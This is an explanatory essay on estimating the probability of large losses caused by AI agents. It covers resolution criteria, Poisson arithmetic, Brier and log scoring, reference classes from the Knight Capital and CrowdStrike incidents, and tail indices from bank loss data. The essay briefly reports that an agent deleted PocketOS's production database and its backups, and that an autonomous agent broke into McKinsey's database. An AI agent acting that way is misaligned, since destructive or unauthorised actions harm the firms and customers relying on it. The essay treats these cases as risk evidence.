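# Forecasting Large Losses Caused by Deployed AI Agents

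## What a forecast of agent-caused loss has to state

An AI agent is a language model or similar system that acts through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only replies in text. Companies now let agents change live software, edit customer records and move money, and some commentators think an agent will soon cost somebody a very large sum. Forecasting such losses means estimating the probability of that event over a period of months or a year. The methods predate agents, and are used by insurers to price rare claims and by seismologists to estimate the chance of a large earthquake. However, agents do not yet have a long record of losses to apply them to.

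Two honest people could agree on the events of the past year and still disagree about whether the forecast "an AI agent will cause a ten-million-dollar loss within a year" came true. To make the forecast checkable, the forecaster has to state in advance what counts as an agent, what access the agent had, whose loss counts, how large the loss must be, and when the period starts and ends. These are the core of the resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true.

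### The five elements

Definitions of an agent vary widely. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools and a choice of actions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, adds that an agent forms plans from high-level instructions and acts with little or no human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of commercial products, is narrower. It includes only products that have write access to a computer, reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, and are open to the public. It lists 30 of 95 candidate systems, leaving out coding-only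 products such as GitHub Copilot and everything that companies build for internal use. This test is reasonable for a catalogue, but a forecast that used it would exclude a fifty-million-dollar loss caused by a bank's in-house agent.

Trout and colleagues include the Air Canada chatbot in their table of agent failures. It invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. The definition given above excludes this case because the chatbot's error was in a text reply. A forecaster cannot rely on an accepted meaning of "AI agent" to settle such cases, since *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents its collection of criteria as a living resource that will keep growing. The forecast needs a single definition, fixed on the day the forecast is made.

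A forecast also has to state what access the agent has. NIST limits its inquiry to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which is a useful minimum. For large losses, the relevant access is production access, meaning permission to change the live systems, data or money that a business depends on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026, according to the founder of the software firm PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the firm's entire production database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider. The same agent confined to a test copy could have done little damage. A forecast should also state whether it covers only agents that were granted their access. Trout and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that exploited a flaw in an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey and gained read-write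 access to its database within two hours. Some readers would classify a loss from such an episode as hacking and others as agent-caused, so the forecast's wording has to settle which applies.

A forecast must also state whose loss it counts. When PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its data, those companies lost reservations as well. Insurers separate first-party loss, which falls on the firm that runs the agent, from liability, which the firm owes to customers or others whom the agent has harmed. A forecast may count one, the other or their sum. It must also choose between gross loss, before recoveries such as restored data, delayed sales or insurance, and net loss, after them. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed evaluation method that nobody has yet validated empirically, would count only the harm beyond a stated baseline of what would have happened anyway.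 The value of the business that passes through the affected system is usually much larger than the loss. If an agent stops a shop that takes ten million dollars in orders a day, and most customers come back the next morning, the shop has lost less than ten million dollars.

The threshold is the size of loss above which an event counts, here ten million US dollars. Fewer events count at a higher threshold, and the tail index describes how quickly losses become rarer as their size increases. The time window needs a start, an end and a rule for which date places a loss inside it, because an agent may cause a loss in November that the firm discovers in January and the public learns of in May.

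Earthquake forecasters have long specified the event, threshold, place and period in their claims. The US Geological Survey chapter *Calculating Earthquake Probabilities for the SFBR* gives the chance of one or more earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 or above in the San Francisco Bay region from 2002 through 2031. It also gives probabilities for periods from one year to a hundred, because the length should suit the decision. For example, a firm choosing this year's insurance needs a one-year probability, not a thirty-year one.

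### Frequency, severity, exposure and base rate

A loss event is one occurrence, with one root cause, that costs somebody money. Frequency is how many loss events occur in a given time, and severity is how much each one costs. Exposure is the amount of agent activity that could produce a loss, counted in firms, agents, runs or single actions. A base rate is how often comparable events have happened per unit of time or use. The reference class is the set of past events or systems used to calculate the base rate.

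Srivastava joins these quantities in a formula for the average loss per unit of exposure:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

The middle factor, the chance that a failure gets past the controls, is easy to forget. If a permission check blocks an agent's wrong command, the agent has failed but caused no loss. Suppose an agent handles a million refunds a year and fails on one in 10,000, one failure in ten gets past the controls, and each of these costs 500 dollars. The firm should expect ten losses a year, totaling 5,000 dollars.

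This average helps little with the original claim. A firm with a one-in-2,000 chance each year of a single ten-million-dollar loss also loses 5,000 dollars a year on average, but its risk is very different from the other firm's. A forecast about a threshold needs the frequency of losses above it. If there were 200 agent loss events a year and one in 200 exceeded ten million dollars (both figures are again assumed), that frequency would be one a year.

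The choice of exposure unit can reverse the apparent trend. Trout and colleagues used public data for 2023 to 2025 to build two indices for frontier AI as a whole, one of incidents and one of usage. Incidents rose to about 3.8 times their starting level while usage rose to about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Neither trend gives the rate for agents with production access. The usage data come mostly from consumers, and the incident index mixes actual harms with harms that companies prevented. Trout and colleagues call the incident index's construct validity weak. A forecast of total incidents has to multiply the rate per use by the expected amount of use, so a falling rate does not by itself mean fewer incidents.

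Measured base rates for large agent losses are scarce. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes its severities from assumed scenarios, explaining that systematic claim histories for agent insurance do not yet exist. It uses records from cyber insurance and ordinary software failures to check the size of losses, but not to estimate how often agents cause them. Any rate in the arithmetic below is therefore an assumption unless the text gives a source for it.

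### From an expected number to a probability

Let λ (lambda) be the expected number of qualifying events per year and t the length of the window in years, so that λt is the number expected in the window. The chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

The reasoning takes only a few steps. Cut the window into n short slices, each with a chance of λt/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice stays empty is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices get shorter this product approaches exp(−λt). Whatever remains is the chance of one event or more. Statisticians call this the Poisson model. For a one-year window it gives:

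| Expected events in the year (assumed) | Chance of none | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 26% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

As the middle row shows, someone who expects one large loss next year should still allow a 37% chance of none, because the average of one includes years with two or more. A near-certain prediction, meaning a probability of about 95% or higher, requires about three expected events, and 99% requires 4.6. Shorter windows require a higher rate of losses. A 95% probability within three months implies three expected events per quarter, or twelve a year, so a person who makes that forecast is in effect claiming that ten-million-dollar agent losses happen about once a month.

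The formula assumes a steady rate. For earthquakes, according to USGS, this means that an event is just as likely the day after the last one as two hundred years later. When the rate changes, the forecaster can replace λ with the average rate over the window. The Bay region had a long-term rate of 0.031 large earthquakes a year, which gives a probability of 61% over thirty years. But activity dropped after the great earthquake of 1906, and the working group's estimate based on more recent activity was 0.018 a year, which gives 42%. The difference comes entirely from the judgement about the rate. For agents, the rate may well be rising. If it rose evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 a year during the window, the average would be one and the probability still 63%. The method therefore works with a growing rate, but the growth may be hard to estimate correctly.

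Independence is the more troublesome assumption. Field, Milner and Porter (2025), in *Risk implications of Poisson assumptions and declustering*, shuffled the dates of simulated California earthquakes, including aftershocks, to remove the clusters. This raised the chance of at least one loss above a given size, because events spread evenly leave fewer quiet periods. Agents could also produce clusters of losses. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that independence "fails sharply" when an upstream model breaks, because all the firms that use it suffer at once. Trout and colleagues judge this danger low or manageable for now because most deployments are narrow, but they expect that to change quickly.

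Counting each affected firm as a separate loss event can overstate the chance of a large loss. If one provider defect occurs a year on average, and each causes a ten-million-dollar loss at three firms, a forecaster who counts firms expects three losses a year. Treating those losses as independent gives a 95% chance of at least one in a year. The correct figure is 63%, because the losses occur only if a defect does. Avoiding this error is a good reason to define a loss event by its root cause. The forecast must then state whether smaller losses from the same defect are added together before the threshold is applied. For example, a hundred losses of 200,000 dollars add up to twenty million.

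Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the probability of at least one event. If a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 5.7 events a year, the average is three, but the probability of at least one event in a year is about 63%, the average of 26% and nearly 100%. Expecting three events on average therefore justifies a probability of 95% only if the forecaster is also fairly sure that the rate is not low.

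### One firm, some firm, and the public record

The forecast "There will be a ten-million-dollar loss" can mean that a particular firm will suffer one, that some firm will, or that the public will learn of one, and these events can have very different probabilities.

Assume 10,000 firms have agents in production, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of such a loss in a year. The probability for any given firm is 0.02%, low enough that a sensible board might focus on other risks. If the losses are independent, the probability that no firm has one is 4,999/5,000 raised to the power of 10,000, or about 14%, so the probability of at least one loss is about 86%. SERC's teaching page *How do I use probability to predict geologic events?* applies the same rule to earthquakes. The Poisson formula, with two expected events, gives about the same result. A commentator who calls a large loss likely somewhere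 in the group and a manager who calls it remote for her own company can therefore both be right.

Most businesses do not have ten million dollars within an agent's reach, so a more realistic version might give 100 large firms a one in 50 chance each and the rest none. The expected number of affected firms is still two, and the probability of at least one loss is 87%. Dependence between firms changes that probability much more. If the only possible cause were a single shared defect that had a one in 5,000 chance of striking all 10,000 firms together, the expected number would again be two, but the chance that any firm suffers a loss would fall to 0.02%. The USGS working group had more confidence in its recent-activity estimate for the region than in the shares it assigned to each fault. Estimates for agents probably also deserve more confidence for the whole economy than for single firms,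 since the total can be roughly right even when nobody knows which firm will have the next loss.

A forecast that a loss "will occur" is separate from a forecast that one "will be publicly reported by 31 December". Trout and colleagues note that reputational incentives discourage firms from disclosing AI failures, and that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent firms, the expected number of losses was two. If half of such losses became public within the year, with a dollar figure attached, the expected number of public ones would be one, and the probability of at least one would be 63%. If only one in ten did, the probability would be 18%. These disclosure shares are assumptions. If no loss has been reported by the end of the year, that counts directly against only the forecast of a public report.

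### Scoring the forecast

Once the window closes and the resolution criteria determine whether the event occurred, a score measures how far the stated probability p was from the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is (p − outcome)². The log score is −ln(p) if the event occurred and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 70% probability to a qualifying loss. If the loss occurs, her Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and her log score is −ln(0.7) = 0.36. If it does not, they are 0.49 and −ln(0.3) = 1.20. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she announced 90% to sound more decisive, her expected Brier score would rise to 0.25 and her expected log score would rise from 0.61 to 0.76. Both scores are penalties, so she does best, on average,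 by stating the probability she believes.

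## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: large losses from automated software before AI agents

Automated software caused losses far above $10 million before companies had AI agents. In 2012, a faulty installation at the US broker Knight Capital set off 45 minutes of unwanted trading and cost the firm about $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Both programs had production access and did their damage faster than people could intervene, so a forecaster might reasonably start a reference class for AI agents with these two incidents. However, it is difficult to estimate a rate from two famous accidents.

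### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss step by step. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router received a customer's "parent" order and sent it to trading venues as one or more smaller "child" orders.

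The fault was in Power Peg, an old function in Knight's router that sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and did not retest the function.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order program due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed it in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

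At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the old code processed 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders for each one after the market had filled it. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. This made the problem worse, because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

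In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million per minute. This average gives an idea of how little time anyone had to step in, though the loss did not build up evenly.

The Knight account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the firm's main monitoring tool depended on a person watching the screen. The lack of an automatic cap explains much of the size of the error that the missed server started.

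Knight Capital's loss is easy to score because it fell on one firm, started inside that firm's own systems, and soon appeared in its accounts. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* puts the final cost at $461.1 million, of which $457.6 million was the trading loss. The first estimate, $440 million, was within 5% of that total. Knight Capital Group (2012) reported the same $461.1 million in its quarterly results, next to a $143 million write-down of assets. The release also gives a $764.3 million quarterly loss to common shareholders, but nearly half of that is a non-cash accounting entry tied to an emergency share issue. The SEC (2013) penalty added $12 million. Any of these figures, even the penalty alone, would be enough for a forecast of a loss of at least $10 million to come true.

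### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's customers run its Falcon software on their own computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company released a configuration update that crashed many of the Windows machines that received it. This was one loss event if events are counted by root cause. CrowdStrike, its customers and their insurers all bore costs, and each published figure covers a different part of those costs.

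CrowdStrike's accounts record what the company spent. Delta Air Lines' figure comes from its chief executive, cited in Gorelick (2024), and United Airlines' comes from a court complaint described in Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Parametrix, a firm that models and insures cloud outages, estimates losses at the largest US companies in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Three other estimates cover only what insurers would pay. They come from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), and from the risk modeler CyberCube and the insurer Coalition, as reported in Carrier Management (2024).

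| Estimator | What the figure covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Its own costs to July 2026, net of insurance | about $181 million | Company accounts, added up |
| Delta, in Gorelick | One customer's cost | $500 million | Chief executive's statement |
| United, in Insurance Business | One customer's covered loss, before insurance | $113.7 million | Court complaint |
| Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | $5.4 billion | Model |
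| Parametrix | The insured part of those losses | $0.54–1.08 billion | Model |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses | $0.3–1 billion | Estimate |
| Coalition, in Carrier Management | Loss in the firm's cyber model | $0.27–0.96 billion | Model |
| CyberCube | Insured losses on standalone cyber policies worldwide | $0.4–1.5 billion | Preliminary estimate |

The largest figure is about thirty times the smallest total that covers the vendor's costs, but the two don't conflict because they measure different losses. Every amount in the table is above ten million dollars, so a forecast that losses would exceed that threshold is correct under any of them. With a threshold of one billion dollars, the answer depends on whose losses count and which estimator the resolution criteria name.

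The running total of CrowdStrike's own costs from the outage has both risen and fallen. The company reported $60.1 million for the year to January 2025, $117.7 million for the year after, and a net $3.6 million for the following six months (CrowdStrike, 2026). The total reached about $196 million in April 2026, then fell to $181 million by July because recoveries exceeded new costs by $14.5 million that quarter. A forecast about a net loss can therefore be true on one date and false on a later one, unless its criteria specify which date's figure to use. Concessions to customers may add to the total. NBC Connecticut reported in 2025 that CrowdStrike expected $43 million in costs from deals it had offered after the outage, on top of its expenses for the incident.

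The $500 million loss is Delta's own figure, and Delta has been suing CrowdStrike since October 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts of March 2026, the parties were still exchanging evidence and CrowdStrike could not estimate what the remaining claims might cost it. Delta's figure is also hard to reconcile with Parametrix's modelled loss of $0.86 billion for all air travel, reported in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, because Delta alone would account for 58% of that total. Delta may have counted more kinds of cost than Parametrix did, or the model may have been too low for an airline that Gorelick describes as harshly hit.

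United's net loss from the CrowdStrike outage could be far smaller than its gross loss. The airline bears the first $50 million itself and has up to $200 million of insurance above that, so it would still lose $50 million if every insurer paid. But according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, a cyber insurer told the court that third parties have already compensated United in full. If the insurer is right about the whole amount, the gross loss is far above the threshold and the net loss is close to zero.

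The modelled totals appeared within two weeks of the outage, before most companies could have known their costs. Guy Carpenter expected insurers to pay a modest share because business-interruption cover usually starts only after 4 to 12 hours, and a quick fix gave many firms the chance to recover before then. Moody's, which Carrier Management also cites, warned that a final insured total would take a long time because policy wordings vary. Artemis reported that PCS, which compiles catastrophe losses, would collect data from insurers to calculate one. A year later, industry sources in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* called the financial effect negligible. They were describing the effect on insurers, who share the cost across a market with about $15 billion in annual premiums, so their assessment is little guide to uninsured losses. Some claims remain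 open. In September 2026, a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to take up a proposed class action, as Curley (2026) reports in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*.

The number of losses is also unsettled, because the CrowdStrike outage would count as one large loss by root cause but as dozens by firm. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, or about 125, and cost them an average of $43.6 million each. Parametrix's averages range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, so many of these companies would pass the threshold and many would not.

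### What two disasters can support

Some people argue that speed and production access are enough for software to cause a large loss, even if it is simpler than an AI agent. The Knight and CrowdStrike incidents support this view. Knight's router followed a simple rule very fast, and CrowdStrike's update reached a great many machines before anyone could stop it. The SEC warned in its Knight order that, without appropriate controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

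Knight already shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups automatically when losses passed a limit. If the router had had a similar cap, the same missed server would probably have cost far less. The two cases show that a fast program with broad access can lose hundreds of millions of dollars when few controls limit it, but we cannot learn from them how often this happens, which we need to know to make a forecast.

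People remember these cases because the losses were enormous, and successful deployments don't lead to regulatory orders, so the cases are a poor sample for estimating how often deployments cause large losses. The SEC gives no count of how often Knight or other brokers deployed new code, and the number of comparable deployments across the economy is unknown. Without that number, we can't tell whether the chance of disaster per deployment is closer to one in a million or one in a billion.

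Selection can also make large losses look rarer than they are. Losses of ten or twenty million dollars rarely become famous, so a count from memory will miss many of them. In October 2011, nine months before its much larger loss, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC described that loss in its order about the later one. A firm that had only the smaller loss might have left no public record of it. Lowering the threshold for what counts as a large loss makes this problem worse, because smaller losses are usually more common, as bank loss records show.

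Counting only Knight and CrowdStrike in the 16 years from 2010 through 2025 gives 0.125 losses a year and, by the Poisson formula, a 12% chance of at least one in any given year. Measuring from Knight to CrowdStrike instead shortens the period to 12 years and raises the chance to 15%, but only because that period begins and ends with a loss. Both counts are incomplete, so the true rate of ten-million-dollar software losses over that period is probably higher, perhaps much higher. Even a complete count would give a rate for ordinary software, not for AI agents.

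### Carrying a rate from old automation to agents

To apply the old record to agents, a forecaster needs at least four quantities:

λ = (L ÷ E) × A × r

L is the number of past losses above the threshold in the chosen reference class. E is the exposure that produced them, here measured in firm-years (one firm running such software for one year). A is the number of firms that will run agents with production access during the coming year. The multiplier r is how many times as likely one of these firms is to suffer a large loss as a firm in the old class was. For Knight and CrowdStrike, only L comes from observation, and it includes only the losses people remember.

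The choice of class changes both L and E. The table below assumes 1,000 firms with agents and sets r at 1, which means that agents are exactly as dangerous as the old software. All the firm-years are also assumptions.

| Reference class | Remembered losses (observed) | Firm-years (assumed) | Expected agent losses in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers whose routers had no automatic firm-wide cap | 1 | 200 | 5 | 99% |
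| All brokers with automated market access | 1 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| All firms with automated software in production | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

A forecaster could use the same two accidents to defend "almost certain" or "almost impossible" just by changing which systems the class includes. The uncapped routers in the top row resemble the agents that people worry about most, but their rate is too high. Investigators picked out the missing cap after the loss, and a class defined around a known disaster is bound to contain one. Even if the 200 firm-years were exact and nobody had picked the class in hindsight, a single observed loss would be consistent with a true expected number of losses anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, using the standard 95% interval. The bottom row avoids the hindsight problem but averages trading routers with payroll scripts, most of which could never lose ten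 million dollars, so its rate is of little use for forecasting losses from an agent that can move money.

The multiplier r has to account for every difference between agents and the older software. Differences in permissions could raise or lower it. Knight's router could commit billions of dollars, whereas an agent that can refund at most 500 dollars at a time would need 20,000 wrong refunds to reach the threshold. But the router could only send orders, while a coding agent with broad credentials may be able to delete a database along with its backups, as happened at PocketOS. Some firms also have a person approve an agent's changes before they take effect, the kind of check Knight lacked, while others let agents run unattended.

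Agents also make different kinds of errors from conventional software. Power Peg failed in the same way whenever the flag called it, and the SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the fault. An agent may handle a request correctly many times and then get it wrong, so passing a test is weaker evidence that it is safe. But errors that vary from run to run may be less likely to accumulate into millions of identical trades. There will probably also be far more agents than order routers, and counting firms misses this if one firm runs ten agents and another runs ten thousand. In the middle row of the table, setting r at 5 raises the chance of a loss from 18% to 63%, and setting it at 0.1 lowers it to 2%. I know of no measurement that would show which value is closer to the truth.

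This formula fits CrowdStrike badly because its customers did not fail independently. When a fault spreads from one supplier, it is more natural to measure exposure by supplier. If 50 vendors (an assumed number) could push updates to thousands of customers at once throughout the same 16 years, the outage was one loss in 800 vendor-years. At that rate, and again with r at 1, the three model providers behind most agent deployments have about a 0.4% chance of such a failure in a year. Doubling the assumed number of vendors would halve this estimate. The estimate also leaves out every loss that begins inside a single customer's systems.

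A forecaster can reduce hindsight bias by choosing the reference class before looking at the losses, based on features known in advance, such as what the software can change, how fast it acts and whether an automatic limit can stop it. The loss data should then come from a source that records both small and large losses. If two defensible classes still lead to very different estimates, the forecast should show both, with the exposure assumed for each.

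## Bank loss records: how the number of losses falls as their size rises

For more than twenty years, large banks have recorded their operational losses under shared definitions, down to losses of about 20,000 euros. Their records therefore include the many ordinary losses that a count of famous accidents leaves out. Anyone forecasting agent losses will have to estimate the number of large losses from the number of small ones, because losses of $100,000 are common enough to count but losses of $10 million are rare. Bank records help with this estimate, which depends mainly on the tail index α, a measure of how fast losses become rarer as they grow.

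### How a bank records a loss

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, writes the rules that national authorities then put into law. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal costs but excludes damage to a bank's reputation.

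The Basel Committee's chapter *Standardised approach*, in force since January 2023, requires banks to keep ten years of data on every event that cost them at least €20,000. For the larger banks, a national supervisor may raise the threshold to €100,000 for the calculation of average annual losses. Canada uses 30,000 Canadian dollars, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*.

The threshold applies to the net cost of an event over the ten years. If a bank loses €16,000 on an event in one year and €7,000 on the same event in the next, the event counts, because the total is €23,000. The bank may subtract a recovery only after it receives the money, so a bank in United Airlines' position could not subtract claims that its insurers were still disputing.

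Gross loss includes write-downs, legal fees and the cost of repairs. It excludes insurance premiums and any upgrades the bank makes after the event. The list of included items does not mention sales lost during an outage, which would be a large part of the cost for an online shop. A bank's loss figure may therefore be lower than a business-interruption estimate for the same failure.

Banks must group all losses with the same root cause into one event. If thieves steal customer data and the bank reimburses hundreds of customers, those reimbursements count as one loss event. But each bank applies the rule only to its own records, so an outage at a shared supplier that hits twenty banks would appear as twenty events.

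Each event has three dates: when it happened, when the bank discovered it and when the loss entered the accounts. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found that banks took an average of 251 days to discover a loss and another 184 to put it in their accounts, or 435 days in total. Technology failures took 139 days, while improper business practices took 827. The Basel Committee requires banks to use the accounting date when they build the data set, so the losses recorded for one year often come from failures in earlier years.

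The rules sort events into seven types, none of them specific to AI. If an agent sent wrong payments, the bank would probably record the loss under "execution, delivery and process management", which lists system misoperation as an example. If an agent took down a system, the loss would probably go under "business disruption and system failures". A bank that follows the rules would therefore record a large loss caused by an agent, but an outsider could not tell from the totals that an agent was involved.

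### Pooling the records

A single bank has too few large losses to study. In the Basel supervisors' 2008 survey, the typical bank had no loss of €10 million or more. Banks therefore share anonymised records through ORX, an association founded in 2002. Its first report covered 63,554 events at 36 institutions, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with €674 billion in gross losses.

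That works out at about €520,000 per event. For 2021, Financial IT reports 85,585 events and €20.3 billion in losses, an average of about €237,000. Aldasoro and colleagues found that large misconduct losses after the 2008 financial crisis caused a spike in the ORX data, and these losses probably explain part of the difference. Totals can also fall quickly, as ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports €13.8 billion for one year, against an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five.

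ORX's most recent figures show that total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but that the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. That increase may matter more for agents than the fall in total losses. However, a few very large failures could triple an average without changing the usual size of a loss, and it is unclear from the published summary whether that happened.

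ORX provides its detailed breakdowns only to members and buyers, and its *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2024) cost non-members £1,500. The best free count of losses by size is in an older source, the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), which has data from 119 banks in 17 countries. The 41 largest of the roughly ten million losses in its table of sizes totaled €21.8 billion, more than the €12.2 billion total for the 9.9 million losses below €20,000.

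### The loss distribution approach

Until recently, a bank could use its loss records to calculate how much capital it needed to survive a very bad year. The usual method was the loss distribution approach, which models the number of losses and their sizes separately and then combines them.

The bank first chooses a frequency distribution, usually the Poisson, which gives the probability of each possible number of losses in a year. It then fits a severity distribution to the sizes of past losses. A computer simulates a year by drawing a number of losses from the first distribution and a size for each loss from the second, then adding up the sizes. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a list of possible annual totals. Their average is the expected loss, and the 99.9th percentile is the total that the bank should exceed in only one year out of a thousand.

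The choice of severity distribution matters most. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, often describes ordinary losses well but may underestimate how often extreme ones occur. Many analysts therefore use the generalised Pareto distribution for the largest losses. When its shape parameter ξ (xi) is positive, α = 1/ξ. *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025) combines the two distributions. Its model had a large positive ξ when fitted to internal-fraud losses at the Italian bank UniCredit from 2005 to mid-2014, which means a very heavy tail.

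Aldasoro and colleagues applied the loss distribution approach to the ORX data, with a Poisson distribution for frequency and a generalised Pareto for severity. They assumed that the number of losses in a year is independent of their size, and that losses in different business lines and years are independent of each other. A fault that affects many business lines at once would violate the second assumption.

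Forecasting whether a loss will exceed a threshold requires only part of this method. If losses arrive at a Poisson rate λ and each has the same chance p of exceeding $10 million, losses above $10 million also follow a Poisson model, with rate λp. The chance of at least one in a year is then 1 − exp(−λp), which can be calculated without simulation. Estimating p is hard because few firms have ever had a loss that large.

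### The tail rule

Let N(≥u) be the number of losses of size u or more, and let u₀ be a smaller size at which losses are common enough to count. Suppose that each time the size goes up tenfold, the number of losses falls by the same factor, wherever we start. Call that factor 10^α. Going from u₀ to 10u₀ divides the count by 10^α, and going on to 100u₀ divides it by 10^α again. The number of tenfold steps from u₀ to u is log₁₀(u/u₀), so we divide by 10^α that many times:

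N(≥u) = N(≥u₀) × (u/u₀)^−α

This is a power law, which plots as a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. A small α means a heavy tail, in which very large losses are relatively common.

Suppose that firms will have 300 agent loss events above $100,000 next year. This number is an assumption. The $10 million threshold is 100 times higher, so we multiply 300 by 100^−α and put the result into the Poisson formula:

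| α (assumed) | Expected losses above $10 million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 1.3 | 0.75 | 53% |

The same 300 small losses can therefore imply a probability of a large loss anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%, depending on α. If two forecasters agree on the number of small losses but disagree about the probability of a large one, they may well be using different values of α. Forecasters can also use the rule to compare market prices for losses at different thresholds.

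We can check the rule against the 2008 bank data. We got the counts below by adding up the size brackets that the Basel Committee published. The last column shows the α that would produce the fall in count from each row to the next.

| Size of loss | Losses of at least this size (observed) | α up to the next size (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 155,713 | 0.94 |
| €100,000 | 34,180 | 0.98 |
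| €1 million | 3,582 | 0.98 |
| €10 million | 374 | 0.96 |
| €100 million | 41 | |

The index α hardly changes from €20,000 to €100 million. If the losses followed a lognormal distribution, α would rise steadily with size. A forecaster who knew only that 34,180 losses exceeded €100,000, and who assumed an α of 1, would have predicted 342 losses above €10 million, compared with the 374 that the banks had.

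### Estimates of the tail index

Pooling losses from banks of very different sizes could produce a straight line even if no single bank's losses followed one. The survey's figures for the typical bank allow a rough check. Among its losses of at least €20,000, the 95th percentile was €418,400, so one in twenty was about 21 times the threshold or more. If the power law holds from €20,000 upwards, this gives an α of 0.99, almost the same as the pooled figure.

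The same calculation gives an α of 1.1 for retail banking, where the 95th percentile was about €296,000, and 0.55 for corporate finance, where it was €4.7 million. These values are approximate because each comes from a single percentile.

Marco Moscadelli made the best-known estimates by fitting generalised Pareto distributions to an earlier Basel survey. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (2026), a study of losses in blockchain-based finance, reports that his values of ξ ran from 0.85 to 1.39 across eight business lines, which corresponds to an α between 0.72 and 1.18. The survey had 89 banks but covered only losses from 2001, and the Basel Committee notes that the terrorist attacks that year had a large influence on the data. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of losses in that survey and 1% in the 2008 one. Moscadelli's range still includes the value of about 1 from the later data.

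Cyber losses may have an even heavier tail. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* cites fits with a ξ as high as 1.60, or an α of about 0.63, and says the tail changes over time. Insurance claims also point to a heavy tail, though they do not give a value for α. The insurer AXA XL examined more than 300 cyber claims from the past decade and found that those above $1 million made up 88% of the cost, according to FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses*.

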